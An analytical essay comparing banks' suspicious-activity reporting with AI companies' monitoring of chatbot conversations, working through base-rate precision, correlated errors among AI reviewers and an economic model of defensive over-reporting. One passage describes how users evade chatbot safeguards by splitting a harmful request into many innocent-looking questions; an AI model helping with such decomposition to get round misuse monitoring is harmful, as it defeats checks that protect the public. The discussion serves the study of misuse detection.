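# What bank monitoring for suspicious activity teaches about monitoring AI users for misuse

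## How banks report suspicion and how AI companies look for misuse

Since Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, banks in the United States have had to keep records on their customers and report some of their activity. The law led to what is now called anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring, in which banks look for customers who move criminal money or finance terrorism and report them to the government. Most other countries now have a similar system. More recently, companies that run AI chatbots have started doing something much like this. They scan conversations for signs of misuse, ban accounts, and sometimes call the police.

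Auditors, economists and courts have had decades to examine the results of bank monitoring. Their findings bear on whether monitoring AI users catches real misuse without too many false alarms, how much privacy it takes away, and whether it shuts out whole groups of people.

In October 2026, a Florida woman was facing a felony charge after she told Anthropic's chatbot Claude about violent ideas and Anthropic reported her (Wilkins, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, 2026). OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September but gave no baseline to compare that number with (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). The US Treasury, meanwhile, is considering asking banks to report less. *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on plans to raise the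 dollar thresholds for reports and to consider how long a bank has known a customer.

### The bank's process

Banks start with know-your-customer (KYC) checks when someone opens an account, verifying who the customer is and what they will use the service for. Banks turn the answers into a risk profile, as *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) explains. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that looks to banking for ideas, summarizes the US rules. A bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity, usually from a government document, and must check the name against lists of known or suspected terrorists. For a riskier customer, such as a company with ties to a high-risk country, the bank also checks who ultimately owns the company and whether the press has linked it to crime.

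The bank then watches the account. The fullest public description of this stage is *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the manual that government examiners use when they inspect banks. The manual comes from the FFIEC, the council through which federal bank regulators coordinate. Some leads come from police inquiries or from tellers who notice something odd. Large banks typically also run software over all their transactions. A simple rule might flag cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, or a run of $3,000 transactions that adds up to $30,000 in 15 days. More adaptive systems compare customers with their own past behavior or with similar customers.

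Software that compares customers only with their own past can miss unusual activity, though. The FFIEC's example is a check-cashing shop, which would normally withdraw cash to pay the people who bring in checks. If a shop has always deposited large sums of cash instead, the software will not flag it. Comparing customers with their own past is a form of user-level monitoring, which judges an account by its pattern of use over time and not only by single transactions or messages.

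When activity trips a rule, the software raises an alert, an automatic flag that a person may then review. An alert is not yet a suspicion, because legitimate events can also trigger one. The FFIEC's examples include house sales and inheritances, which bring a large and unusual credit into an account. So an analyst opens the KYC file, looks at the surrounding activity, perhaps searches the news, and writes up a conclusion with a recommendation on whether to report. The analyst does not have to establish that a crime took place, which is the job of the police.

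A designated person or committee makes the final decision. The legal test appears in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the online text of the federal regulation. A bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or someone is trying to hide that it does.
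- The customer arranged the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation.

The clause about unexplained transactions is so broad that a bank can be required to report a customer it does not connect with any particular crime, because it cannot make sense of a payment. The FFIEC acknowledges that the decision to file is "an inherently subjective judgment". It tells examiners to check whether the bank has a sound process, and not to fault a decision against filing unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

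The bank has 30 days to file the report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. This period begins when the bank's review produces a suspicion, which may be some time after the alert. If the matter is urgent, such as a laundering scheme in progress, the bank must also telephone the police at once. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. FinCEN is the American financial intelligence unit, the state body that receives SARs and passes them to investigators. It keeps the reports in a database that law enforcement agencies can search. An investigator who finds a useful report can ask for the bank's supporting documents, and the bank must provide them without a subpoena or a warrant.

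Banks get little feedback on the reports they file. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed representatives of banks and other filers for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024). They wanted more frequent updates on which threats matter and more tips on how to write a useful report. FinCEN surveys law enforcement agencies about its products, including the SAR database, but between 2018 and 2022 only 2 to 10 percent responded. FinCEN therefore cannot reliably tell banks what investigators think of the reports.

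Filing a SAR does not close the account. If the activity continues, the bank reviews it and files again, roughly every four months under the FFIEC's text, and it should have criteria for when to end the relationship. Police sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open, but the choice remains the bank's. (The regulators' newer guidance, from January 2021 and October 2025, takes precedence over the manual on repeat reports, on keeping a customer after a report, and on how far a bank must document a decision not to file.)

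Nobody at a bank may tell a person involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it, or reveal that a report exists, and the bank must refuse if a private litigant subpoenas the report. One reason is that a warned suspect could move the money. FinCEN also considers confidentiality important to maintaining a "vigorous" reporting regime, presumably because bank staff would report less freely if customers could find out. But secrecy means that customers with an innocent explanation get no chance to give it.

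The law also protects the bank from liability for making a report or for not telling the customer about it, even when the bank files voluntarily on a sum below $5,000. A bank that fails to file a required report may be violating the Bank Secrecy Act.

Banks also send FinCEN currency transaction reports (CTRs), which are easy to confuse with SARs. FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025) describes the two reports as the primary means by which banks comply with the Act. Under the rules in FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a bank must file a CTR within 15 days whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash, whether or not the transaction seems suspicious. To calculate the amount, the bank adds up all the cash it knows went in, or all the cash it knows came out, for the same person on one business day. Some commercial customers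 are exempt.

People sometimes split a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid a CTR, which banks call structuring. Structuring is illegal in itself, and a bank that suspects it must file a SAR, so trying to avoid the automatic report can lead to the discretionary one. *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) explains that, under the regulators' October 2025 guidance, a bank need not file a SAR unless it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the CTR.

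### The AI company's process

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's procedure, with a focus on violence. The account is the company's own and mentions no outside examiner of the kind that inspects banks, but it is detailed enough to follow in the same order.

OpenAI's description has no step that corresponds to the identity check. It starts with the chatbot, which the company trains to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could help someone commit violence, while still answering neutral questions about topics such as history or prevention. Much attempted misuse presumably ends with a refusal and no further consequence.

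To detect misuse, OpenAI runs automated tools over what users write and how they behave. These include classifiers (models trained to sort harmful text from harmless), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. The Google DeepMind paper explains how a company can keep costs down by having a small model check every prompt and pass only the uncertain cases to a larger one. Probes, which are small networks that take the chatbot's internal activations as their input, cost even less.

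The Google DeepMind paper lists six possible inputs for these tools, running from the current prompt and the chatbot's draft answer to the user's past conversations, other users' conversations, and background information about the person. Adding inputs raises the cost and, for some of them, the intrusion on privacy. But a tool that checks only one message can miss a good deal. OpenAI notes that a message may look harmless alone and worrying as part of a pattern "within a long conversation—or across conversations". For example, users can get around an AI system's safeguards by breaking a harmful request into many innocent questions, a known method that the Google DeepMind paper also mentions. A filter that judges each message separately will miss this, just as a filter set at $10,000 misses structuring through a string of $9,000 deposits.

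A flagged conversation or account goes to trained human reviewers. OpenAI says it limits the reviewers' access to user data. They look at the exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time, because automated tools can detect a signal without capturing what the person meant. The reviewers may dismiss the flag, find a policy violation, escalate the case for closer review, or conclude that the user may commit violence.

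OpenAI aims to respond to a bannable offense by immediately cutting off the person's access, banning their other accounts, and stopping them from opening new ones. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, also provide for "other penalties" besides loss of access, so lesser measures are possible. The user can appeal the decision. OpenAI is thus more open with its users on this point than a bank is allowed to be with the subject of a SAR, who gets neither notice nor a hearing.

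Police referral, a company's own decision to tell law enforcement about a user, is the last step and is meant to be rare. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria and, in difficult cases, advice from mental health and behavioral experts. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It applies this standard flexibly because a user planning an attack may never mention the target, the means or the timing. The standard is still far higher than a bank's "reason to suspect", and banks would file hardly any SARs under it. An AI company that used the banks' standard would report every conversation that it found suspicious and could not explain.

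American law leaves most decisions about reporting misuse to the company. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describes the law as of March 2025. A provider may disclose a user's communications to the authorities if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, but it has no clear obligation to do so. Online services must, however, report any child sexual abuse material they detect to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, though they have no duty to look for it. OpenAI does look for it, and in November 2026 it released a new detection tool, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

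### Where the two differ

| | Bank | AI company, on OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Identity, cash, transfers and account history | The content of conversations, and behavior over time |
| Who decides | A compliance officer or committee, after an analyst's review | Trained reviewers, with expert advice on difficult cases |
| Sanction | None automatic; the bank may close the account, and police may investigate | Refusal of an answer, or a ban that the user can appeal |
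| Who receives reports | FinCEN, for every SAR; police as well if the matter is urgent | Police, in rare cases; the national center for child abuse material |
| What feedback returns | General guidance, and surveys that few agencies answer | Users' appeals; OpenAI describes no regular feedback from police |

The most important difference is in what each side observes. A bank sees amounts, dates and names and has to infer the purpose of a transaction, while a chatbot company can often read the purpose in the user's own words. This surely makes blatant misuse easier to detect. But people also write crime novels, vent about their bosses and ask about last week's shooting, and OpenAI's reviewers have to tell these apart from real plans to do harm. Conversations are also more intimate than bank statements, and De Mello Barreto argues that courts might therefore demand stronger safeguards for AI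 records than the Supreme Court required when it upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in 1974.

Chats also have no natural unit of measurement. The $10,000 threshold for cash is crude, but any clerk can apply it and any customer can know about it. No number separates an acceptable amount of talk about poison from too much, so AI companies have no real equivalent of the CTR. The closest is a hash match with a known illegal image, which a tool can find without anyone having to interpret the content.

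An AI company has more ways to respond than a bank. It can decline to answer one question and leave the account alone. The Google DeepMind paper lists several other measures short of a ban, such as ending the conversation, adding hidden text that nudges the chatbot toward refusing, having a model rewrite the answer without the harmful part, or switching the user to a weaker model. In some cases the paper favors adding hidden text over ending the conversation, because it does less damage when the detector is wrong. A bank can turn down a payment, but a SAR only informs investigators, often after the money has moved.

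Finally, AI companies have nothing like FinCEN. Every American bank files its reports there, so an investigator can combine reports from several banks on one person. De Mello Barreto points out that a user banned by one AI company can move to another, which will not know about the ban unless somebody tells it.

### Who has drawn the comparison

Before ChatGPT existed, *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) proposed that companies renting out AI tools look for misuse by analyzing how customers use them. In its main example, facial recognition, a very high rate of requests or many faces in each image could point to surveillance of a population, and repeated searches for one face could mean that the customer is tracking someone. To catch dangers that nobody had foreseen, the paper suggested looking for customers whose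 usage differs from their own past usage or from other customers' usage. Bank software does something similar, but the paper never mentions banks and takes the method from network security, where a change in traffic can reveal an intruder.

Javadi and colleagues also worried that providers would prefer to "play dumb" for legal reasons. Under EU law as it stood in 2020, an online service could escape liability for illegal content as long as it did not know about it. A provider that monitored its customers might learn of such content and lose that protection. American banks have the opposite incentive because they get immunity for reporting.

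Proposals that borrowed explicitly from finance came later, and at first they concerned developers more than users. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) called on the US government to make cloud companies verify who rents large amounts of computing power and report high-risk customers. The proposal deliberately left out smaller AI models, on the grounds that a threshold low enough to catch them all would collect too much information to be useful. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, extended the idea to the users of AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Its version includes most of what banks use, such as identity documents, risk profiles, monitoring, and suspicious activity reports to the police. No such scheme existed when BlueDot wrote. BlueDot listed as drawbacks the expense and the danger of linking what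 people confide to their verified names.

De Mello Barreto used the Bank Secrecy Act as a fairly narrow legal precedent. He suggested, based on the Act, that a legislature could require AI companies to keep certain records if the requirement covered specific high-risk patterns and the government needed proper legal process to see the records.

The Google DeepMind paper makes the broadest use of the comparison. It lists financial crime prevention, cybersecurity, content moderation and the screening of DNA orders as fields with "relatively mature approaches" that AI monitoring could learn from. It picks out KYC checks for users who want access to dangerous capabilities, alerts for sudden jumps in usage or connections from high-risk countries, and penalties for evading the monitoring, modeled on the ban on structuring. The paper cites regulations, examiners' manuals and compliance guides, which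 establish that banks have detailed procedures, but it offers no evidence on how many launderers those procedures catch or how many innocent customers they flag.

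## Why rare offences and one-sided penalties produce false alarms

Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if it screens everyone for something that hardly anyone does. If the state punishes a company only for missing crimes, the company has a reason to report those flags, however weak they are. The first claim follows from arithmetic, while the second comes from an economic model of bank reporting, and the evidence for it is more mixed.

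### Precision when offenders are rare

The base rate is the share of all users who are offenders. Recall is the share of offenders whom a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent users whom it flags. Precision is the share of flagged users who are offenders, which is what a reviewer or police officer most wants to know. A low false positive rate doesn't guarantee high precision, though people often assume it does.

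Suppose a service has N users, a base rate of π, and a detector with recall s and false positive rate q. There are πN offenders, and the detector flags sπN of them. There are (1 − π)N innocent users, and the detector flags q(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the true flags by all the flags makes N cancel out:

precision = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

By Bayes' rule, even an accurate detector flags mostly innocent people when offenders are rare enough. For example, a chatbot might have one billion users, of whom 10,000 are planning a serious crime, a base rate of one in 100,000. A detector with 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 9,900 of the offenders and about one million innocent users. Its precision would be 9,900 divided by 1,009,890, or just under 1%, so about 99 of every 100 flagged users would have done nothing wrong.

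The same detector does much better when the offense is more common:

| Base rate | Precision of this detector | False positive rate needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 1 in 900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 in 9,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1 in 909,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1 in 9.1 million |

So to reach 90% precision in a single stage, the chatbot company would need a false positive rate of about one in a million, roughly a thousand times lower than the detector's. It would also struggle to confirm that a detector was that accurate. If a test on three million innocent accounts produced no false flags, the company could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million, but it would first have to establish that all three million users were innocent.

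Computer security researchers met this problem long ago. Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, an intrusion detector's false alarm rate, rather than its ability to spot intruders, limits its performance.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) rearranges the formula to make it easier to use. The likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false positive rate, and the detector above has a ratio of 990. Multiplying this ratio by the odds that a random user is an offender gives the odds that a flagged user is one. For half of all flags to be right, the likelihood ratio must equal the odds against a random user being an offender, which are 99,999 to 1 in the chatbot example. The paper is about the software that American courts use to label defendants as high risk before trial. Typically, between 2% and 5% of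 defendants are re-arrested for a violent crime. At a base rate of 3%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half of its high-risk labels to be right, but current tools have ratios between 2 and 6, according to published evidence.

Pollanen also proves that recalibrating a detector cannot help if it leaves the ranking of users unchanged. Recalibration can make a score of 0.3 correspond to a real probability of 30%, but every cut-off on the old scale still has an equivalent on the new one that flags the same people. Raising the cut-off can reduce false alarms, but it also lowers recall. If a stricter cut-off lowered recall to 50% and the false positive rate to one in a million, the chatbot company would catch 5,000 offenders and flag 1,000 innocent people, for a precision of 83%. Whether a real detector could achieve this depends on how closely the most suspicious-looking innocent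 users resemble the offenders.

The formula also explains why a company can learn little about deployment from high precision on a benchmark. On a test set with equal numbers of offenders and innocent users, the chatbot detector would have a precision of 99.9%. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that misuse is much rarer in the real world than in a benchmark, and they report recall with the false positive rate held below 10% instead of precision. That is sensible for comparing monitors, but a 10% rate across a billion users would mean 100 million false flags. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses the same formula to recompute precision at a realistic base rate for deployment.

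The false positive rate depends on who the innocent users are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that when attacks made up 2% of cases, one detector's precision fell from 12% to 4% if all the harmless cases were hard to tell from attacks. Chatbot companies get plenty of harmless requests that look like misuse, such as those from crime novelists and security researchers.

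### Adding a second reviewer

Banks and AI companies both have someone check the automatic flags. Suppose a second stage with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate reviews every flag in the chatbot example. It confirms 9,405 of the 9,900 true flags and about 10,000 of the million false ones. Precision rises from 1% to 48%, and the system as a whole still catches 94% of offenders. However, this requires about a million reviews, which at ten minutes each would take one person about 84 years of full-time work.

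The 48% is optimistic because it assumes that the second stage makes mistakes on these million people no more often than on innocent users in general. The first stage flagged these people because their text looked criminal, and a second stage that reads the same text is likely to find it suspicious for the same reasons. A passage from a thriller that fools a small classifier may well fool a larger model or a tired human.

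*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), a study of language models judging which of two answers was better, gives some idea of how much this could matter. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If that factor applied here, the second stage would wrongly confirm 7.7% of the false flags. About 77,000 innocent people would remain, and precision would be only 11%. The judges were not looking for misuse, so the factor is a rough guide at best. Shared judgment would probably also help the second stage confirm more of the offenders whom the first stage caught, but at most 495 more.

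Adding more reviewers of the same kind brings diminishing returns. Hossain and colleagues calculate that n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Their ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

It is less clear how much a company gains by using a different model as its second reviewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, which suggests choosing one from another developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) similarly found that two reviews by the same model overlapped in 52% of the defects they found, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. However, Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as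 those from a single company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a different type of judge and found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors, so chaining the two helped little.

A second stage probably helps most when it has information that the first stage lacked. For example, a bank analyst can open the customer's file and learn about a house sale, whereas a model that rereads only the flagged message gets no new evidence.

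### More evidence per user, and narrower targets

User-level monitoring is one way to get new evidence. If a user sets off two independent signals, each as good as the detector in the example, the likelihood ratios multiply to 980,100 and precision rises to 91%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same problem in computer security, where hackers are a tiny share of users. It proposes "waiting-time" policies for responding to signals instead of acting on every one.

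But one person's signals are rarely independent. A novelist whose first chapter triggers a flag will probably trigger another with the second. More data also creates more chances for a false alarm. If the 0.1% false positive rate applied to each message rather than each user, a person who sent 1,000 innocent messages in a year would have a 63% chance of at least one flag.

A company could respond by requiring many warning signs before it acts. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches 15 or more. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one indicator. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is about one in 30 decillion, but the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000, and an innocent person matches five on average by luck alone. In a city of a million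 innocent people, about 226 would be flagged. At that rate, the system would wrongly flag about 226,000 of a billion users, so even if it caught all 10,000 offenders, only about 4% of the people it flagged would be offenders.

On these numbers, a stricter threshold greatly reduces false alerts, although Pollanen concludes that beyond a critical scale no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure. By the same method of calculation, raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 cuts false alerts from 226,000 per billion people to about 350, but it also misses offenders with fewer than 20 matches.

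The more serious problem is that users differ in how active they are. Someone with twice the typical amount of recorded activity will have ten chance matches on average instead of five, and has a 0.35% chance of reaching 20, which is about 10,000 times the chance for a typical user. If only 1% of a billion users were this active, they alone would add about 35,000 false alerts. User-level monitoring can therefore wrongly flag many heavy users even if it rarely flags typical users by mistake.

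*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* applies similar reasoning to groups. If the police watch one community more closely, its innocent members collect more recorded "risk factors", so a tool that counts those factors will be less precise for that community even if both communities offend at the same rate. Pollanen gets a sixfold gap in precision in an example with invented numbers. The example assumes that offenders' records look the same in both communities, and the gap narrows if closer policing also adds to those records.

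Another option is to monitor fewer people. Suppose the chatbot company checks only the one million users who ask about some hazardous topic, and half of the 10,000 offenders are among them. The original detector then produces 4,950 true flags and 995 false ones, for a precision of 83%. But the company misses the other 5,000 offenders, and the innocent users it still monitors, such as chemists, are the hardest to tell from offenders. If the false positive rate among them is 1% rather than 0.1%, precision falls to 33%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this kind of targeting for actions, with interactions checked only at high-value decision points.

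Narrowing the definition of the offense makes offenders rarer, which lowers precision unless the false positive rate falls faster. It does fall that fast when the target is an exact copy of a known illegal image, but probably not when the target is "planning an attack". Broad categories include more offenders, which raises precision. If 1% of users break some minor rule, the detector in the example is 91% precise at finding them. A company could therefore truthfully report high precision for its bans as a whole while being wrong about most of the people it suspects of planning violence.

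The precision a company needs depends on what it does to the people it flags. A precision of 1% might be tolerable if the chatbot declines to answer one question, but it would be terrible if the police visited a million homes because of the flags.

### Takáts's model of "crying wolf"

The analysis so far assumes that the firm only wants to be right. In practice, what it reports also depends on the consequences it faces for each kind of mistake. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) studies this decision with the first formal model of money-laundering enforcement. The paper became an IMF working paper in 2007 and a journal article in 2011.

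The model has two players, a bank and a government, and a single transfer of money. With some probability below one half, the transfer is money laundering. Events then unfold in this order:

1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it doesn't, it learns nothing and cannot report.
2. A bank that monitors receives a high or a low signal. The signal is right more often than not, but never certain.
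3. The bank decides whether to report, which costs it money.
4. The government sees whether there is a report, but not the signal. It then chooses how hard to investigate. More effort costs more and gives it a better chance of discovering the truth.
5. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

Takáts assumes that a bank faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. This follows American practice, in which regulators fined banks for failing to file reports but never for reporting legal transactions. A bank that fails to report also cannot defend itself by arguing that it saw little sign of crime, because nobody can later reconstruct what its staff knew.

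The bank's decision comes down to a comparison of two costs. Reporting costs c for certain. Staying silent costs the fine F, but only if the transfer is laundering (probability p) and the government finds out (probability d). A bank that wants to minimize its costs therefore reports when

p × d × F ≥ c, or equivalently p ≥ c / (d × F)

If the government uncovers every unreported case, the threshold is the reporting cost divided by the fine. With a cost of $1,000 per report, a $100,000 fine gives a threshold of 1%. A $10 million fine lowers it to 0.01%, so the bank reports a customer who is 99.99% likely to be innocent. If the government uncovered only one unreported case in ten, the two thresholds would be 10% and 0.1%.

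These fines would also determine whom the chatbot company reports, assuming that the government finds every offender. A user flagged by the first stage has a 0.98% chance of being an offender. This is just below the 1% threshold for a $100,000 fine, so under that fine the company reports only the users whom the second stage confirms. Under a $10 million fine the threshold is 0.01%, so the company reports everyone the first stage flagged, and the second-stage review no longer affects who is reported. Even among the 990,000 people whom the reviewers cleared, 495 are offenders, which is 0.05%, or five times the threshold.

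This is called defensive reporting, which means that a firm files a report to avoid a penalty and not because its suspicion is strong. Each report makes sense for the bank, but together they make it harder for the government to find criminals. Suppose, again for illustration, that 10% of transfers are laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time. If the bank reports only high signals, half of the reported transfers are laundering and only about 1% of the others are, so the government knows where to look. If the bank reports everything, 10% of the reported transfers are laundering, which the government already knew. On Takáts's assumption that the cost of an investigation rises with the square of the effort, the government then prosecutes less than a quarter as much laundering as when the bank reports only high signals, the same amount as it would with no reports.

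As fines rise from zero, prosecutions first increase and then fall, a pattern Takáts calls the "Information Laffer curve". When fines are very low, the bank doesn't monitor. In a middle range, it monitors and reports only highly suspicious transactions. Above that range, it reports everything. Very high fines leave society worse off than no fines, because the bank pays for monitoring and reports that help nobody.

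### Takáts's remedies

The most direct remedy is to lower the fines, but sometimes no fine is both high enough to make the bank monitor and low enough to stop it from reporting everything. In the example with 10% laundering and a 90% accurate signal, this happens when monitoring costs more than 7.2 times as much as filing a report.

Takáts therefore proposes charging banks a fee for each report. The fee makes weak reports unprofitable, so the government can keep the fine high enough to justify monitoring. It also gives banks a reason to consider that every additional report makes the others less informative, which they would otherwise ignore. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, because the fee is meant to change incentives, not to raise revenue. Another proposal is a safe harbor, a period during which regulators promise not to fine banks that have reported well.

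One counterintuitive result is that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates a more harmful crime harder anyway, which raises the chance that it catches a launderer the bank didn't report. The bank then lowers its threshold for reporting even if the fine stays the same. By this reasoning, Congress made a mistake when it toughened penalties in the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

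### Does the evidence support the model?

In Takáts's American data, fines and reports rose while prosecutions eventually fell. Fines and restitution for money laundering, including those on individuals, rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's own fines for neglecting SARs grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and other depository institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions with money laundering as the most serious offense peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering hardly changed. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks had learned to "file more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

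The data fit the model but are a weak test of it. Prosecutions peaked two years before the Patriot Act and three years before FinCEN started issuing its SAR fines. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after September 2001. The count also leaves out cases in which a SAR helped convict someone of a more serious crime, such as drug trafficking. The growth in reporting is easier to establish. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look* found that filings were 55% above their earlier trend after the Patriot Act. Filings reached a record 4.1 million in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters.

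Bankers describe their incentives as Takáts does. Baer (2018), *Combating Money Laundering and Other Forms of Illicit Finance*, is Senate testimony by the president of a trade association owned by 25 large banks. Baer knew of no bank that regulators had punished for filing spurious SARs, and said that examiners concentrate on the reports a bank did not file. According to Baer, many penalties involved no laundering, only too few alerts or SARs. If so, banks have a stronger incentive to report than in Takáts's model, where the fine depends on a proven crime. A bank would compare the cost of filing a report with the chance that an examiner might later disagree with a decision not to file, which can happen even when the customer is innocent.

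Baer was lobbying for lighter rules, and this account seems at odds with the FFIEC manual's advice that examiners should rarely fault a single decision. But banks may reasonably worry more about what examiners do than about what the manual advises. Banks also have some reason to avoid filing too many reports. *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, by the law firm Adams and Reese, warns them that a sudden surge of weak reports can look like a sign of poor controls.

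Two Italian studies test the theory more directly and reach different conclusions. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, followed 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, of which inspectors visited 325. They compared inspected banks with similar uninspected ones before and after each visit. Inspections raised the number of reports by about 18%, mostly when the authorities then took disciplinary action. If banks had only been crying wolf, the increase should have been limited to low-quality reports, but high-risk reports increased too.

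This is good evidence that pressure on banks does not always ruin the information. It is also consistent with Takáts's model, which predicts that penalties improve reporting up to a point that Italian banks may not have reached. The inspections were not random, so the result depends on the comparison banks being similar enough to the inspected ones.

dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied Italy between 2009 and 2012, just after it replaced fixed reporting criteria with a system that relies on banks' own assessment of risk. They concluded that false reports probably increased while missed cases decreased. They did not observe the missed cases, however, and inferred the trend from a theoretical model of their own.

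### What the model leaves out

In Takáts's model, the government weighs the harm from laundering, investigation costs and the bank's costs, but not the harm to innocent customers who are investigated. A false report therefore matters in the model only because it wastes money and attention. Counting the harm to those customers would presumably make the best fine even lower.

The amount of laundering is also fixed in Takáts's model. In the model by dalla Pellegrina and colleagues, a potential launderer decides whether to break the law by comparing the risk of punishment when guilty with the risk of being wrongly punished when innocent. If banks report nearly everyone, obeying the law offers little protection, so over-reporting weakens deterrence as well as making reports less informative. Bankers in this model also lose reputation when they make false reports, which doesn't happen in Takáts's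 model.

Takáts also assumes that the bank earns nothing from the transfer, whereas real banks make money from their customers, including criminal ones. *Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2022) finds that banks under more pressure to make a profit report more laxly and attract criminal customers, which leads to more suspicious activity. Counties with more competition and less profitable banks had more suspicious activity reports (SARs). Reports can therefore rise because banks fear penalties or because they pursue profit and attract criminals, and the total alone doesn't show which. A real bank can also close the account to avoid deciding whether to report, which the model does not allow.

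The model's most important assumption is probably that a report is a bare yes and the government has nothing else to guide it. Real SARs contain a written account, and Italian banks rate each report's risk from 1 to 5. According to Baer, investigators also generally read a SAR only if the bank specially flags it or a word search connects it to an existing case. An extra report does little harm in a database that people search by name, and it may turn out to be useful years later. It does much more harm if someone has to read each report as it arrives, as the police would with an urgent warning about a chatbot user. The crying-wolf problem may therefore be worse for AI companies' police referrals than for SARs, if the companies ever come under pressure to make many referrals.

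Most AI companies are now at the low end of Takáts's curve. American law generally does not penalize them for failing to report a dangerous user, so the model predicts too little monitoring rather than too many reports. Even the duty to report any child sexual abuse material they detect gives companies some reason not to look for it. A law that punished companies for every attacker they missed, but not for reporting innocent people, would give them the same incentives as banks. AI companies already face something like Takáts's reporting fee, because users may leave if they learn that a company reports innocent people. Banks face less of this pressure because secrecy rules stop their customers from finding out.

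## Tests of detection systems on labelled data

The chatbot example used invented error rates. To measure real ones, researchers need labelled data, meaning cases that somebody has already sorted into suspicious and innocent. They run a detector on labelled cases that were not used to build it and compare its flags with the labels. Banks have such data but rarely share it, so much of the published research uses simulated customers.

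### A test on a Norwegian bank's transactions

*Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) is one of the few large studies on real data. The data came from DNB, Norway's largest bank, where two of the five authors worked.

When DNB's rules raised an alert, staff either dismissed it after a quick check or passed it to investigators, who decided whether to report it. Jullum and colleagues took alerts from April 2014 to December 2016 and added a random sample of transactions that had never triggered an alert. They trained their model on the data up to June 2016 and tested it on the following six months.

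| | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transactions, no alert | 13,782 | 2,410 |
| Alerts dismissed after a quick check | 12,746 | 2,186 |
| Investigated but not reported | 1,036 | 224 |
| Reported to the authorities | 603 | 147 |

The model used about 1,100 variables, covering the transaction itself, two months of account history for both sender and recipient, the outcomes of earlier alerts, and personal details such as age, sex and nationality. It was trained with XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors of the earlier ones. For each transaction, the model estimates the probability that the bank would report it. Staff can then review transactions from the highest probability to the lowest.

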